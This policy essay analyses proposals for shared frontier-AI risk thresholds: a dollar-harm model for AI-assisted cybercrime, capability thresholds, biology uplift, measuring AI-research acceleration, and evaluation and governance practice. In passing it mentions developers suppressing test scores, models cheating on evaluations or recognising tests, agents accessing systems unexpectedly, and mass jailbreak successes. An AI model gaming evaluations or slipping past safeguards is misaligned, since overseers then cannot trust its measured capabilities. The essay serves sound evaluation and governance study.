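Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and her co-authors reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses and a survey of American individuals, both scaled up to the whole world, with global spending on cybersecurity. Their total includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, across 859,532 complaints.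 Anterola and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound because it counts only reported losses.

They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They then suppose that the public can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and that this leads to 20% more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed. Those 1.92 million extra successes would add $19.2 billion in harm.

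| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Success rate without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for accounts | $80bn | 10% | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Simple malicious software | $40bn | 10% | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud | $85bn | 17% | 15% | 20% | $15bn |
| Ransomware, small businesses | $55bn | 20% | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
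| Ransomware, large companies | $100bn | 50% | 10% | 60% | $12bn |
| Data theft, large companies | $50bn | 50% | 10% | 60% | $6bn |
| Unknown flaws, hardened targets | $25bn | 20% | 5% | 1% | $0.06bn |
| Attacks through suppliers | $35bn | 10% | 5% | 1% | $0.18bn |
| Critical infrastructure | $18bn | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01bn |
| Attacks on a whole country | $12bn | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | Under $0.01bn |
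| Total | $500bn | | | | $67.9bn |

The two 60% figures come from The Last Ones, the UK institute's 32-step simulated network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. The researchers chose most of the other figures and fitted the ten rows to the $500 billion total. They call the calculation illustrative and warn against using it in release decisions until someone has independently validated it. Because the total includes defence spending, the table attributes a share of companies' security spending to each successful attack, though that spending may not rise in proportion to the number of attacks.

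The test result has little influence on the total. A model that never completed The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion, because the first four rows, which describe less skilled criminals, account for 73% of the harm. Raising the model's success rate from zero to 60% adds only another $18 billion.

Even the 60% is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they multiply the probabilities of the separate stages of such an attack, mostly using SaferAI's figures for a ransomware gang, and they don't explain the difference. Using 8.4% in both rows would make the total about $52 billion.

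The table also applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts. It keeps the old rates for criminals who were already active, although they could use the same model. The researchers' general formula would give everyone the higher rate. Phishing would then add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion, and the first six rows together would add about $164 billion instead of $68 billion.

### The multiplier for release conditions

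The harm a model adds depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the harm by 1 for ordinary public access through a company's servers, and by a larger or smaller number for other release conditions.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8bn |
| The public, on the company's servers | 1 | $67.9bn |
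| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3bn |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32bn |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01bn |

The multiplier for vetted customers varies with the type of attacker. Identity checks would stop most petty criminals, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate company.

The paper's first formula applies the multiplier to all the harm criminals do once they have AI, including the $500 billion they would have done without it. The later formula and the tables apply the multiplier only to the added $67.9 billion.

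Only the later formula makes sense, because the first also applies the multiplier to harm that has nothing to do with the model. If only a developer's own staff can use a model, the multiplier is about zero, and the first formula would cut total harm from $567.9 billion to almost nothing, even though other cybercrime would continue. If the weights can be downloaded, the multiplier is two, and the first formula would put the added harm at $635.8 billion instead of $135.8 billion. A regulator who used the first formula would be far too strict with downloadable models and far too lenient with restricted ones.

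Developers can also use the multiplier in reverse to work out how strong their safeguards need to be. To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public release. If cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion a year, the target is 0.7%, and if it costs $100 billion, the target is 7%.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 shows what evidence a developer would need. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI first limited the model, which is designed to find and attack software weaknesses, to a few vetted customers. It planned to extend access within weeks to every approved customer of its programme for authorised security work. On Anterola and colleagues' scale, vetted access looks acceptable for a model like Mythos Preview, at $0.32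 billion a year. But they guessed their multipliers, which they offer as targets for auditors to check. Nobody can tell whether the multipliers fit OpenAI's programme without knowing how often impostors pass its checks, how often attackers take over a genuine customer's account, and how much misuse the monitors miss.

### How far the dollar figure can move

| Changed assumption | Added harm with public access |
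|---|---|
| None | $67.9bn |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100bn a year | $13.6bn |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8bn |
| The model never completes The Last Ones | $49.9bn |
| AI defences prevent 75% of the added harm from less skilled criminals | $30.7bn |
| AI defences prevent all of that harm | $18.25bn |
| Existing criminals also succeed more often | About $164bn |

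Every figure is far above $1 billion, which the researchers consider their firmest result. However, the added harm is proportional to the number of extra attempts, which they don't vary and nobody has measured. If the increases in attempts were a seventieth of the assumed size, the total would fall below $1 billion.

The $1 billion limit is also very low for a yearly total. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, a model would exceed the limit by raising that total by 0.2%. No one could detect such a change when the baseline might be $100 billion or $1 trillion. The limit would probably rule out most useful public models, and it would do little to distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones. The figure comes from the California and New York laws, which apply it to a single incident, not to a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and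 use the figure only as a rough reference.

The calculation also does not fully translate one company's threshold into another's. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in April 2026, and the model completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. The method implies that public access to the model would add about $55.9 billion in harm a year. Google DeepMind has not published the number needed to determine whether that counts as "severe" under its threshold.

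### A minimum threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their minimum threshold on whether a model can complete The Last Ones at all, not on dollars. They propose that a developer must add stronger safeguards once its model can do so. No model had completed it before 2026, and they think a threshold at any success above zero is easier to defend than one at, say, 5%.

Testers would fix the number of attempts in advance, use the same software for every model and allow 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. The token limit matters because models got up to 59% better results with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

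One higher threshold would cover models that find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves, and another would cover models that break into hardened targets from start to finish. For the first, the researchers suggest CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws. The best score in its original study was about 20%. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, but it used a subset of the tasks and its own software, so the two scores aren't comparable.

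Under the lowest threshold, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to act in April 2026. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5 because its own framework required them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulation, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

The statistical part of the rule needs repair because one lucky run can still decide the result. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent this by calculating a confidence interval for the model's success rate and requiring its lower end to be above zero. But they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for success rates, and a single success always meets the requirement under this method. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is 0.25%.

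The result then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would cross the threshold in 40% of ten-run tests and 79% of thirty-run tests. Raising the required lower end from zero to 1% would help, because a model would then need two successes in ten attempts. But someone would have to justify the 1%, and the researchers chose zero to avoid having to justify a number like that.

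The best models are also well past the lowest threshold, since GPT-6 Astra has broken into the much harder Zero Energy. That threshold may now be most useful for open-weight models, which are less capable than the best models and whose developers can't add safeguards after release.

### Why biology produces no number

The companies' wording is more similar on biological weapons than on cyberattacks. Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's first level all concern help for people with limited training or resources. But similar wording doesn't give testers a shared measurement. As Anterola and colleagues note, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed CB-1. It added that, read literally, its description of CB-2 already fitted many models.

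The researchers would use the same formula as for cyberattacks, with casualties in place of dollars. For cybercrime, they can check each part of the formula against surveys, breach reports and simulations. For biology, specialists can still give estimates, but there is almost nothing to check them against. Sophisticated biological attacks are almost never attempted, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

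Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply their probabilities. At some stages an attacker has several options. If two independent ways of obtaining a material each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19% (1 − 0.9²), so an estimate that considered only one would be too low.

They argue that help with planning matters little while the physical stages remain hard. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage supports this only if people can already plan well without AI. Suppose novices produce a workable plan 80% of the time and complete all the other stages 1% of the time, for an overall chance of 0.8%. Perfect planning help would raise that only to 1%, whereas help that raised the chance of completing the other stages to 10% would raise it to 8%. But if novices produced a workable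 plan only 20% of the time, perfect planning help would make them five times as likely to succeed overall, even with the physical stages as hard as before.

The missing evidence is a test that covers the whole chain, that independent groups have validated, and that current models haven't already mastered. Existing tests each fall short in some way:

- The virology troubleshooting test still leaves models room to improve, but it covers mainly one stage.
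- Anthropic's trials with human users cover more of the chain, but only in the laboratory, and outsiders can't repeat them. People scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under Anthropic's warning line of 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so chance could explain both the rise and the fall.
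- RAND compared attack plans written with AI and with only the internet in 2024 and found no significant difference. It rated whole plans, which gives no probability for each stage.

Anterola and colleagues want specialists to estimate every stage of an attack separately, with and without AI. A developer could then use those estimates to simulate the whole attack many times. A model would reach the proposed threshold if there were at least a 10% chance that it doubled an attacker's success rate, and if the improvement came from the stages where attackers now get stuck. A group led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, is working on this problem for the EU, and SaferAI is responsible for the group's risk models.

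### Measuring the pace of AI research

AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress so much that people have less time to prepare for every other danger and understand the resulting models less well. Because these systems would not cause one particular kind of harm, there is no attack to divide into stages, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead.

| Company | Threshold |
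|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at double the rate expected without much help from AI, with automation a plausible cause |
| OpenAI | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

They derive a common rule from these: progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They argue that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds amount to the same extra progress. A company moving at twice the trend speed for a year makes two years' progress, a gain of 12 months. At five times the trend speed for three months, it makes 15 months' progress, also a gain of 12 months.

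A company can still reach one threshold without reaching the other. A company that progressed at four times its normal speed for a year would gain three extra years of progress without reaching five times the trend. The researchers chose the threshold that is harder to reach because they think all three companies have implicitly accepted it.

Applying the rule takes three steps. Testers first measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. They then fit a trend to a company's scores over a fixed period, either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024. The period has to stay fixed, because a trend that kept absorbing faster progress might never show a break. Finally, they compare a new model with an earlier one that the company released at least three months before:

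pace = (new score − earlier score) ÷ years between the two releases

If the pace is at least five times the trend, the company has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic published the scores needed to try this on Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier, a pace of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had gained 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the new pace is about 2.7 times the earlier trend. To reach five times, Mythos Preview would have needed to gain 30 points instead of 16. Comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6, released only 61 days before, gives 3.3 times, but the rule excludes such a short gap.

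Both results are above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but that threshold refers to a full year's progress and depends on whether automation explains it.

The researchers read the scores off a chart, so each could be slightly wrong. If each were off by a point, the result would be between about 2.1 and 3.4, still well below five. The choice of trend could matter more. If Anthropic's earlier progress had been below 8.7 points a year, Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that the 2024 trend will be steeper than the longer one if progress had already sped up by then. Two testers could therefore reach different conclusions from the same scores because they chose different years.

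Other measures of progress don't provide an easy check. Anthropic calculated its scores from its own selection of benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. METR measures the length of the tasks models can complete, but by May 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks.

Companies also measure their own automation. Google DeepMind says it may use information about its own progress to judge whether a model has reached the company's threshold for accelerating AI research. This is sensible because the company knows best how its researchers use AI, but outsiders can't check the conclusion. The common rule needs less inside information, although someone independent would have to run the benchmarks.

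Release dates can hide an acceleration. Suppose a company gains 30 points in 134 days, exactly five times Anthropic's earlier trend, but releases the model 60 days later. Measured by release date, its pace looks like only 3.5 times the trend. The company may have a good reason to wait. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A fair test would use the date when staff could first use the model, which normally only the developer knows.

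The rule doesn't show why progress sped up, so a company that bought far more computing power could cross the threshold with little automation. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress increases other risks whatever its cause. They also accept that the rule is backward-looking, since a model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research. Google DeepMind has a second threshold, for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost. Because this threshold is based on ability, a company could reach it before any change in the trend appeared.

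### Three objections to a common minimum

Once developers can claim to meet an agreed minimum, those with stricter thresholds may relax them, since customers and officials will probably ask only about the minimum. This is a serious problem for AI research, because the proposed rule is the hardest of the companies' thresholds to trigger. If Anthropic replaced its doubling threshold with five times the trend, it could progress much faster before it had to act. The danger is smaller for cyberattacks, because the proposed minimum would have applied to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI already rated High, and would have given Anthropic a threshold where it had none. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring companies to explain publicly any loosening of their own thresholds.

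Crossing a danger threshold brings extra safeguards, so a developer that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to lower its model's score. It might train the model to refuse the task or give it poor tools. An independent tester could guard against this by running the simulation with the model's safeguards off. Training on published tests can also raise a model's score, and accidental training on the simulation's contents could push a model over the threshold. Testers would therefore have to keep those contents private and replace them regularly, checking that each new version is as hard as the last.

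The last objection, that a single number hides the judgement behind it, applies to the $67.9 billion figure as much as to SaferAI's estimates. But thresholds stated in words hide judgement too. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. With the dollar estimate, a criminologist can at least argue that phishing attempts will rise by 2% rather than 20%, and anyone can recalculate the total.

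## What the shared framework would have to contain

Developers who share a threshold will make comparable decisions only if they also test, calculate and report in comparable ways, so a shared framework has to cover much more than thresholds.

### The main proposals

The most detailed proposal is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025 for the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act.

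*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) draws on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It has four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, published another framework the same year.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, has a narrower aim. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators on running automated tests of language models. It does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, uplift studies, or the interpretation of results, so two institutes could follow it fully, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model should be released.

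Ziosi and colleagues help explain why some components are harder to agree on than others. They sort 39 open problems in managing the risks of advanced AI into three types. About a fifth of the problems lack scientific consensus. Another third are practices that people agree on but don't carry out properly. Nearly half are conflicts between AI and established risk management, which generally assumes a product with a known purpose and a record of past accidents. The last column of this table shows which type of problem applies to each component.

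| Component | What the proposals ask for | What remains unsettled | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and scenarios | Four named risks, with scenarios for each (EU Code) | Dangers with no precedent | Conflict with standard methods |
| Indicators | A list of abilities and tendencies to assess (EU Code) | How well test results predict real effects | No scientific agreement |
| Elicitation and runs | State-of-the-art elicitation (EU Code), repeated trials (network) | How much effort is enough | No scientific agreement |
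| Baseline | A human or AI comparison where it helps (network) | Which baseline everyone should use | Poor implementation |
| Thresholds and margins | Thresholds with a safety margin (EU Code) | Consistent use by companies | Poor implementation |
| Safeguards | An allowance for safeguards that fail (EU Code) | How well safeguards work and how long they last | No scientific agreement |
| Internal use | Decisions on development and use as well as release (EU Code) | How companies approve internal use | Poor implementation |
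| Reporting | A report on each model (EU Code), full test logs (network) | Which details help to reduce risk | Poor implementation |
| Retesting | Monitoring after release (EU Code) | How to connect data on use with earlier estimates | Conflict with standard methods |
| Incident reports | Compulsory reports of serious incidents (EU) | A shared definition, and a link to corrective action | Poor implementation |
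| Decision-makers | Assigned responsibilities at every level (EU Code) | Not assessed | Not classified |

### Risks, scenarios and indicators

Without a common list of risks, a developer can leave out a danger, as Anthropic did when it dropped cyber operations from its thresholds. The EU Code prevents this by naming four risks that need particular attention. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four headings for its risk tiers.

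The Chinese list is closer to the European one than its headings suggest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses models for cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Cyber offence is on both lists, and persuasion corresponds to manipulation on the European list. The other three are mostly ways people could lose control of an AI system, so a shared framework could place them under loss of control.

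A risk such as "cyber offence" is too general to test against, because it could mean stealing a pensioner's savings or shutting down a power station. The Code therefore requires developers to write scenarios for each risk they identify. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically, and company frameworks pay less attention to a model's tools and users than to its abilities. Tools and users can greatly change the danger. For example, a model with internet access can attack computers it could not otherwise reach. After the incidents of July 2026, the scenarios should also include one in which an agent causes harm during testing.

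Indicators connect each scenario to something testers can measure. The Code gives developers 13 abilities and nine tendencies to start from, which Prandi and colleagues set out in full. Some are fairly concrete, such as using tools, but others, such as "autonomy", are vague enough that two laboratories could choose entirely different tests. The international network tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to record whether the test measures it directly or measures only something related.

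A framework probably shouldn't name permanent benchmarks, because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes finding the best methods as "an evolving challenge". Drafters could instead write rules for choosing and retiring tests into the framework, and list the current tests in an annex that experts can update quickly.

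### Elicitation and the number of runs

Weak elicitation produces a score that is too low, and every later step starts from that score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's rule that developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match their effort to both the resources of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. But the summary gives no minimum level of effort, so a tester who spent two days and one who spent two months could both say they had used state-of-the-art methods.

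The network's guidance is more practical. Evaluators should divide a benchmark's tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators who improve their prompts on the tasks used for the final score can raise that score without learning anything about how the model handles new tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

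The rule works badly for small benchmarks. With Cybench's 40 puzzles, the final set would contain only 8 to 12. If a model solved 6 of 10 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 26% to 88%. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks usually matters more. Evaluators could avoid the problem by improving their prompts on a different set of puzzles and keeping all 40 for the final score.

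Evaluators also have to choose between treating every model identically and eliciting each model's best performance. The network recommends always scoring answers the same way, but allows different prompts when evaluators want to measure what a model can do at its best. Anterola and colleagues would use the same software for every model, which makes comparison easier but could understate the capabilities of a model that needs different tools. A framework could require one result under standard conditions for comparing models, and another with the best available elicitation for checking models against the threshold.

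The network recommends several runs per task but doesn't set a minimum. A developer can calculate one from the risk framework's threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 10%, a developer needs 29 runs without a success. A threshold of 5% requires 59 runs and a threshold of 1% requires 299, so regulators who choose a very low threshold also make testing expensive.

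### Baselines, thresholds and margins

Each record should state both a fixed baseline, which shows how far the total risk has risen, and a baseline of the models available now. Ziosi and colleagues treat the mixture of baselines as an implementation problem. That seems optimistic, because a company whose model looks harmless next to its competitors' has a reason to resist a fixed baseline.

Under the Code, a threshold must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, the testers missed some of its ability, or users get around the safeguards. Without a margin, a model that succeeds 19% of the time would be cleared under a 20% threshold, even though a slightly better tool could push it past 20% the following month. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out. Companies can add one without any new scientific discovery, though somebody has to justify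 its size.

The framework also needs a rule for a model that poses several risks at once. Older industries sometimes accept an increase in one risk if a reduction elsewhere is at least as large. This is hard to apply to AI because nobody has a common unit for stolen money, deaths and manipulated voters. A simpler rule is to withhold any model with an unacceptable risk. A model with four risks just below the limit would still pass, so the framework might also need a limit on the combination.

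### Safeguards and use before release

Developers can credit a safeguard with reducing risk only if they have evidence that it works. Safety standards rank protective measures by how likely they are to remain effective, with safe design first, followed by guards and protective devices, then instructions to users. For an AI model, removing dangerous material from the training data is the closest equivalent to safe design, while a filter on the model's answers is a guard.

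Research summarised by Ziosi and colleagues suggests that filtering training data can keep a model from learning complex scientific knowledge, but doesn't reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also train a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge, but determined users can often recover it. In one public competition, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

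A framework should therefore require specialists to try to defeat each safeguard, and require the developer to report how much time and access the specialists had. Otherwise a developer could treat an untested filter as sufficient protection. The network's guidance excludes safeguard testing.

Safeguards for customers can't prevent harm inside the developer's own laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) explains that signatories to the Code must base decisions about development, use and release on whether the risks are acceptable. But outsiders know little about how companies approve internal use, and some researchers suspect that many companies have no proper procedure. Researchers have suggested borrowing rules from organisations that handle dangerous pathogens or experimental reactors. For AI, such rules would specify who may run a new model, which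 tools and networks it may access, and who monitors it.

Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that Britain's AI Security Institute also published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear before release, while developers train and test their models.

### Reports, retests and incidents

Signatories to the Code send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for these models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, compares these reports to system cards. Developers must give their reasons for releasing the model, but they may express a risk in words, as a position in a grid, or in numbers. If one company wrote "moderate" and another "a 1–2% chance of €10–50 million in damage", nobody could tell which risk was larger. A shared format would have to require numerical ranges, or at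 least define each word by a numerical range.

The network wants evaluators to keep full logs of each test, along with the model version, the settings and any abandoned approaches. The logs let a reviewer check whether a model cheated, for example by finding an answer file left in the test environment. Evaluators should also report any sign that the model recognised that it was being tested. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as biological datasets and working jailbreaks. A framework could provide for both openness and confidentiality with a public summary and a confidential file.

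A test result goes out of date when the model, its tools or its safeguards change. Developers should write down before release which events will trigger a new test. If they wait until something happens, they'll be deciding whether to revisit their own release decision while customers depend on the product.

Incident reports can show that an earlier estimate was wrong, but only if the framework requires someone to compare the two. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that few reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. Databases also use different definitions and incompatible fields, so researchers struggle to combine records or trace an incident to a failed safeguard.

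Finally, someone has to be responsible for acting on this information. The Code requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking each risk. Without a named person, the testing team can assume leadership has weighed the danger, while leadership assumes the testing team has cleared the model.

### A cyber risk from scenario to decision

In this invented record, a developer assesses whether its new model would help criminals attack hospitals.

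| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Three criminals use the model to enter a regional hospital's network and lock its files |
| Indicator | Control of the patient-records server in a simulated hospital network, version 1.2 |
| Elicitation | Prompts and tools improved on five other networks, 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Fixed baseline | The best public model of January 2025: no successes in 40 attempts |
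| Current baseline | The best public model today: 1 success in 40 attempts |
| Result without safeguards | 6 successes in 40 attempts, or 15% (95% interval 6% to 30%) |
| Threshold | 20%, lowered to 10% as a safety margin |
| Result with safeguards | No successes in 40 attempts by specialists trying to get past them |
| Estimated harm with safeguards | €4 million a year (range €1 million to €20 million) |
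| Internal use | Isolated network, live monitoring, 12 approved staff |
| Decision | Release on the company's servers, but not as downloadable weights |
| Retest | After a new version, a new tool, a successful bypass or six months |
| Decision-maker | The head of risk, by name, with any written objections |

The model's 15% success rate is below the 20% threshold but above the lowered one, so the developer has to add safeguards. It then hires specialists to try to bypass them. The specialists fail in all 40 attempts, which rules out success rates above about 7% and so meets the 10% limit. Twenty failures would have ruled out only rates above about 14%, and the developer could not have justified the release. Anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards, so an open release has to be judged on the 15% figure, which is too high.

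A developer that considered only marginal risk could have made a different decision. The new model succeeded six times and the best public model once. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear about 11% of the time. The developer could therefore report "no statistically significant uplift" and release the model without safeguards.

Specialists estimate the harm. They expect gangs like this one to attack 100 hospitals a year, and think the model, with its safeguards, will raise their success rate from 5% to 7%. That would mean two more successful attacks a year, each costing €2 million. Suppose investigators then link nine successful attacks to the model within a year. If the estimate of two were correct, nine or more would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 years. The investigators would have to examine each case, because some of the nine might have succeeded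 without the model, but the developer could no longer rely on its original estimate.

### What a second laboratory would need

Under the Code, a model evaluation must be reproducible. To repeat the hospital test, a second laboratory would need:

- the same version of the model, with its safeguards off for one set of runs and on for the other
- a copy of the simulated network, with its version number
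- the exact prompts, tools, settings and token limit
- the rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded
- the logs of all 80 attempts on the new model, including the failures
- the methods that the specialists used against the safeguards, and the time they had

The second laboratory still wouldn't get exactly the same result. NAAIMES notes that a model's answers can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, partly because of how the provider processes requests in batches. If the second laboratory counted nine successes instead of six, chance could easily explain the difference. If it counted 20, the two laboratories should compare their logs to find out whether one had used better tools or made a mistake.

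The second laboratory also needs more access than an ordinary customer. Studies cited by Ziosi and colleagues suggest that testers who see only a model's answers miss some of its risks. Developers worry that deeper access could expose their designs, while outside evaluators may want to keep their tests secret. Researchers have proposed secure computing environments and encrypted tests to protect both sides, but have done little work on the problem. The simulated network would also have to stay confidential, so only qualified laboratories could repeat the test.

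Repeating every test in full would be expensive. AISI describes advice from the French institute to begin with light tests and go further only if they reveal something that could change a decision. In this case, the second laboratory could first repeat ten of the attempts without safeguards. But the safeguards passed because 40 attempts in a row failed, and ten more failures from a laboratory working alone would rule out only success rates above 26%. A light test can therefore reveal a problem but can't confirm that the safeguards are good enough.

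### What each side would accept

Supporters of all three views could accept most of the framework: written scenarios, serious elicitation, enough runs, tests of safeguards, rules for internal use, detailed reports, retests, incident reports and a named decision-maker. Capability thresholds and harm estimates both depend on sound scores, and sceptics of current tests have asked for many of these improvements.

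They would disagree about which entry in the hospital record should decide the release. Someone who favours capability thresholds would compare the 15% with the lowered threshold and might regard the €4 million as a guess. Someone who favours estimating harm would ask why the threshold was originally 20%, and whether the model's benefits justify a cost of €4 million a year. A sceptic would point out that all 40 failures came from one simulated network, and would want a small trial release before a general one.

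They would also disagree about indicators and baselines. Sceptics doubt that a model's control of a simulated server is much evidence of what it could do to a real hospital with its own security staff. Those who measure risk by expected harm need a baseline to calculate how much the model adds, whereas a capability threshold can work without one.

METR's example framework for a hypothetical developer combines several of these approaches. The developer judges whether a risk is unacceptable by considering test results, threat modelling, the possible scale and probability of harm, and a safety margin. This uses more of the evidence than any single rule would, but it leaves the developer free to emphasise whichever part supports the decision it prefers.

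A stricter version would let any one of these kinds of evidence block a release. A high score would require safeguards even if the estimated harm was small, and a high estimate would require them even if the score was low. Sceptics could accept this rule most easily, since it treats evidence of danger as more reliable than evidence of safety. But three separate grounds for delay would produce more false alarms than one, which would burden developers and users.

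## Who should set the standard and check compliance

Someone has to write a shared framework, decide how strict it is and check whether developers follow it. Companies and governments are trying three arrangements. Under industry self-regulation, developers agree on a standard and hire outsiders to check their compliance. Under disclosure with outside verification, each developer writes its own rules but is legally required to publish them and report incidents. Under binding duties, every developer must meet requirements set by law, and a regulator can punish those that don't.

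### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, welcomed the approach. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls it in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

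Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set dates for some of the promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how it will introduce controls to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as they did in the Hugging Face attack. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

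The accord's main advantages are its speed and its membership. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have auditors and board reviews within about four months of signing, faster than almost any legislature could require them. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose heads have resisted other proposals for oversight. But Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, have not signed. Each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the milestones that CNA reports requires it to publish the auditor's findings.

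### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body that sets common standards for the industry. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the funding should "likely mostly come from industry", because the organisation would need highly paid specialists and a great deal of computing power.

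Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the federal government to oversee their planned standards body. The plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Li (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

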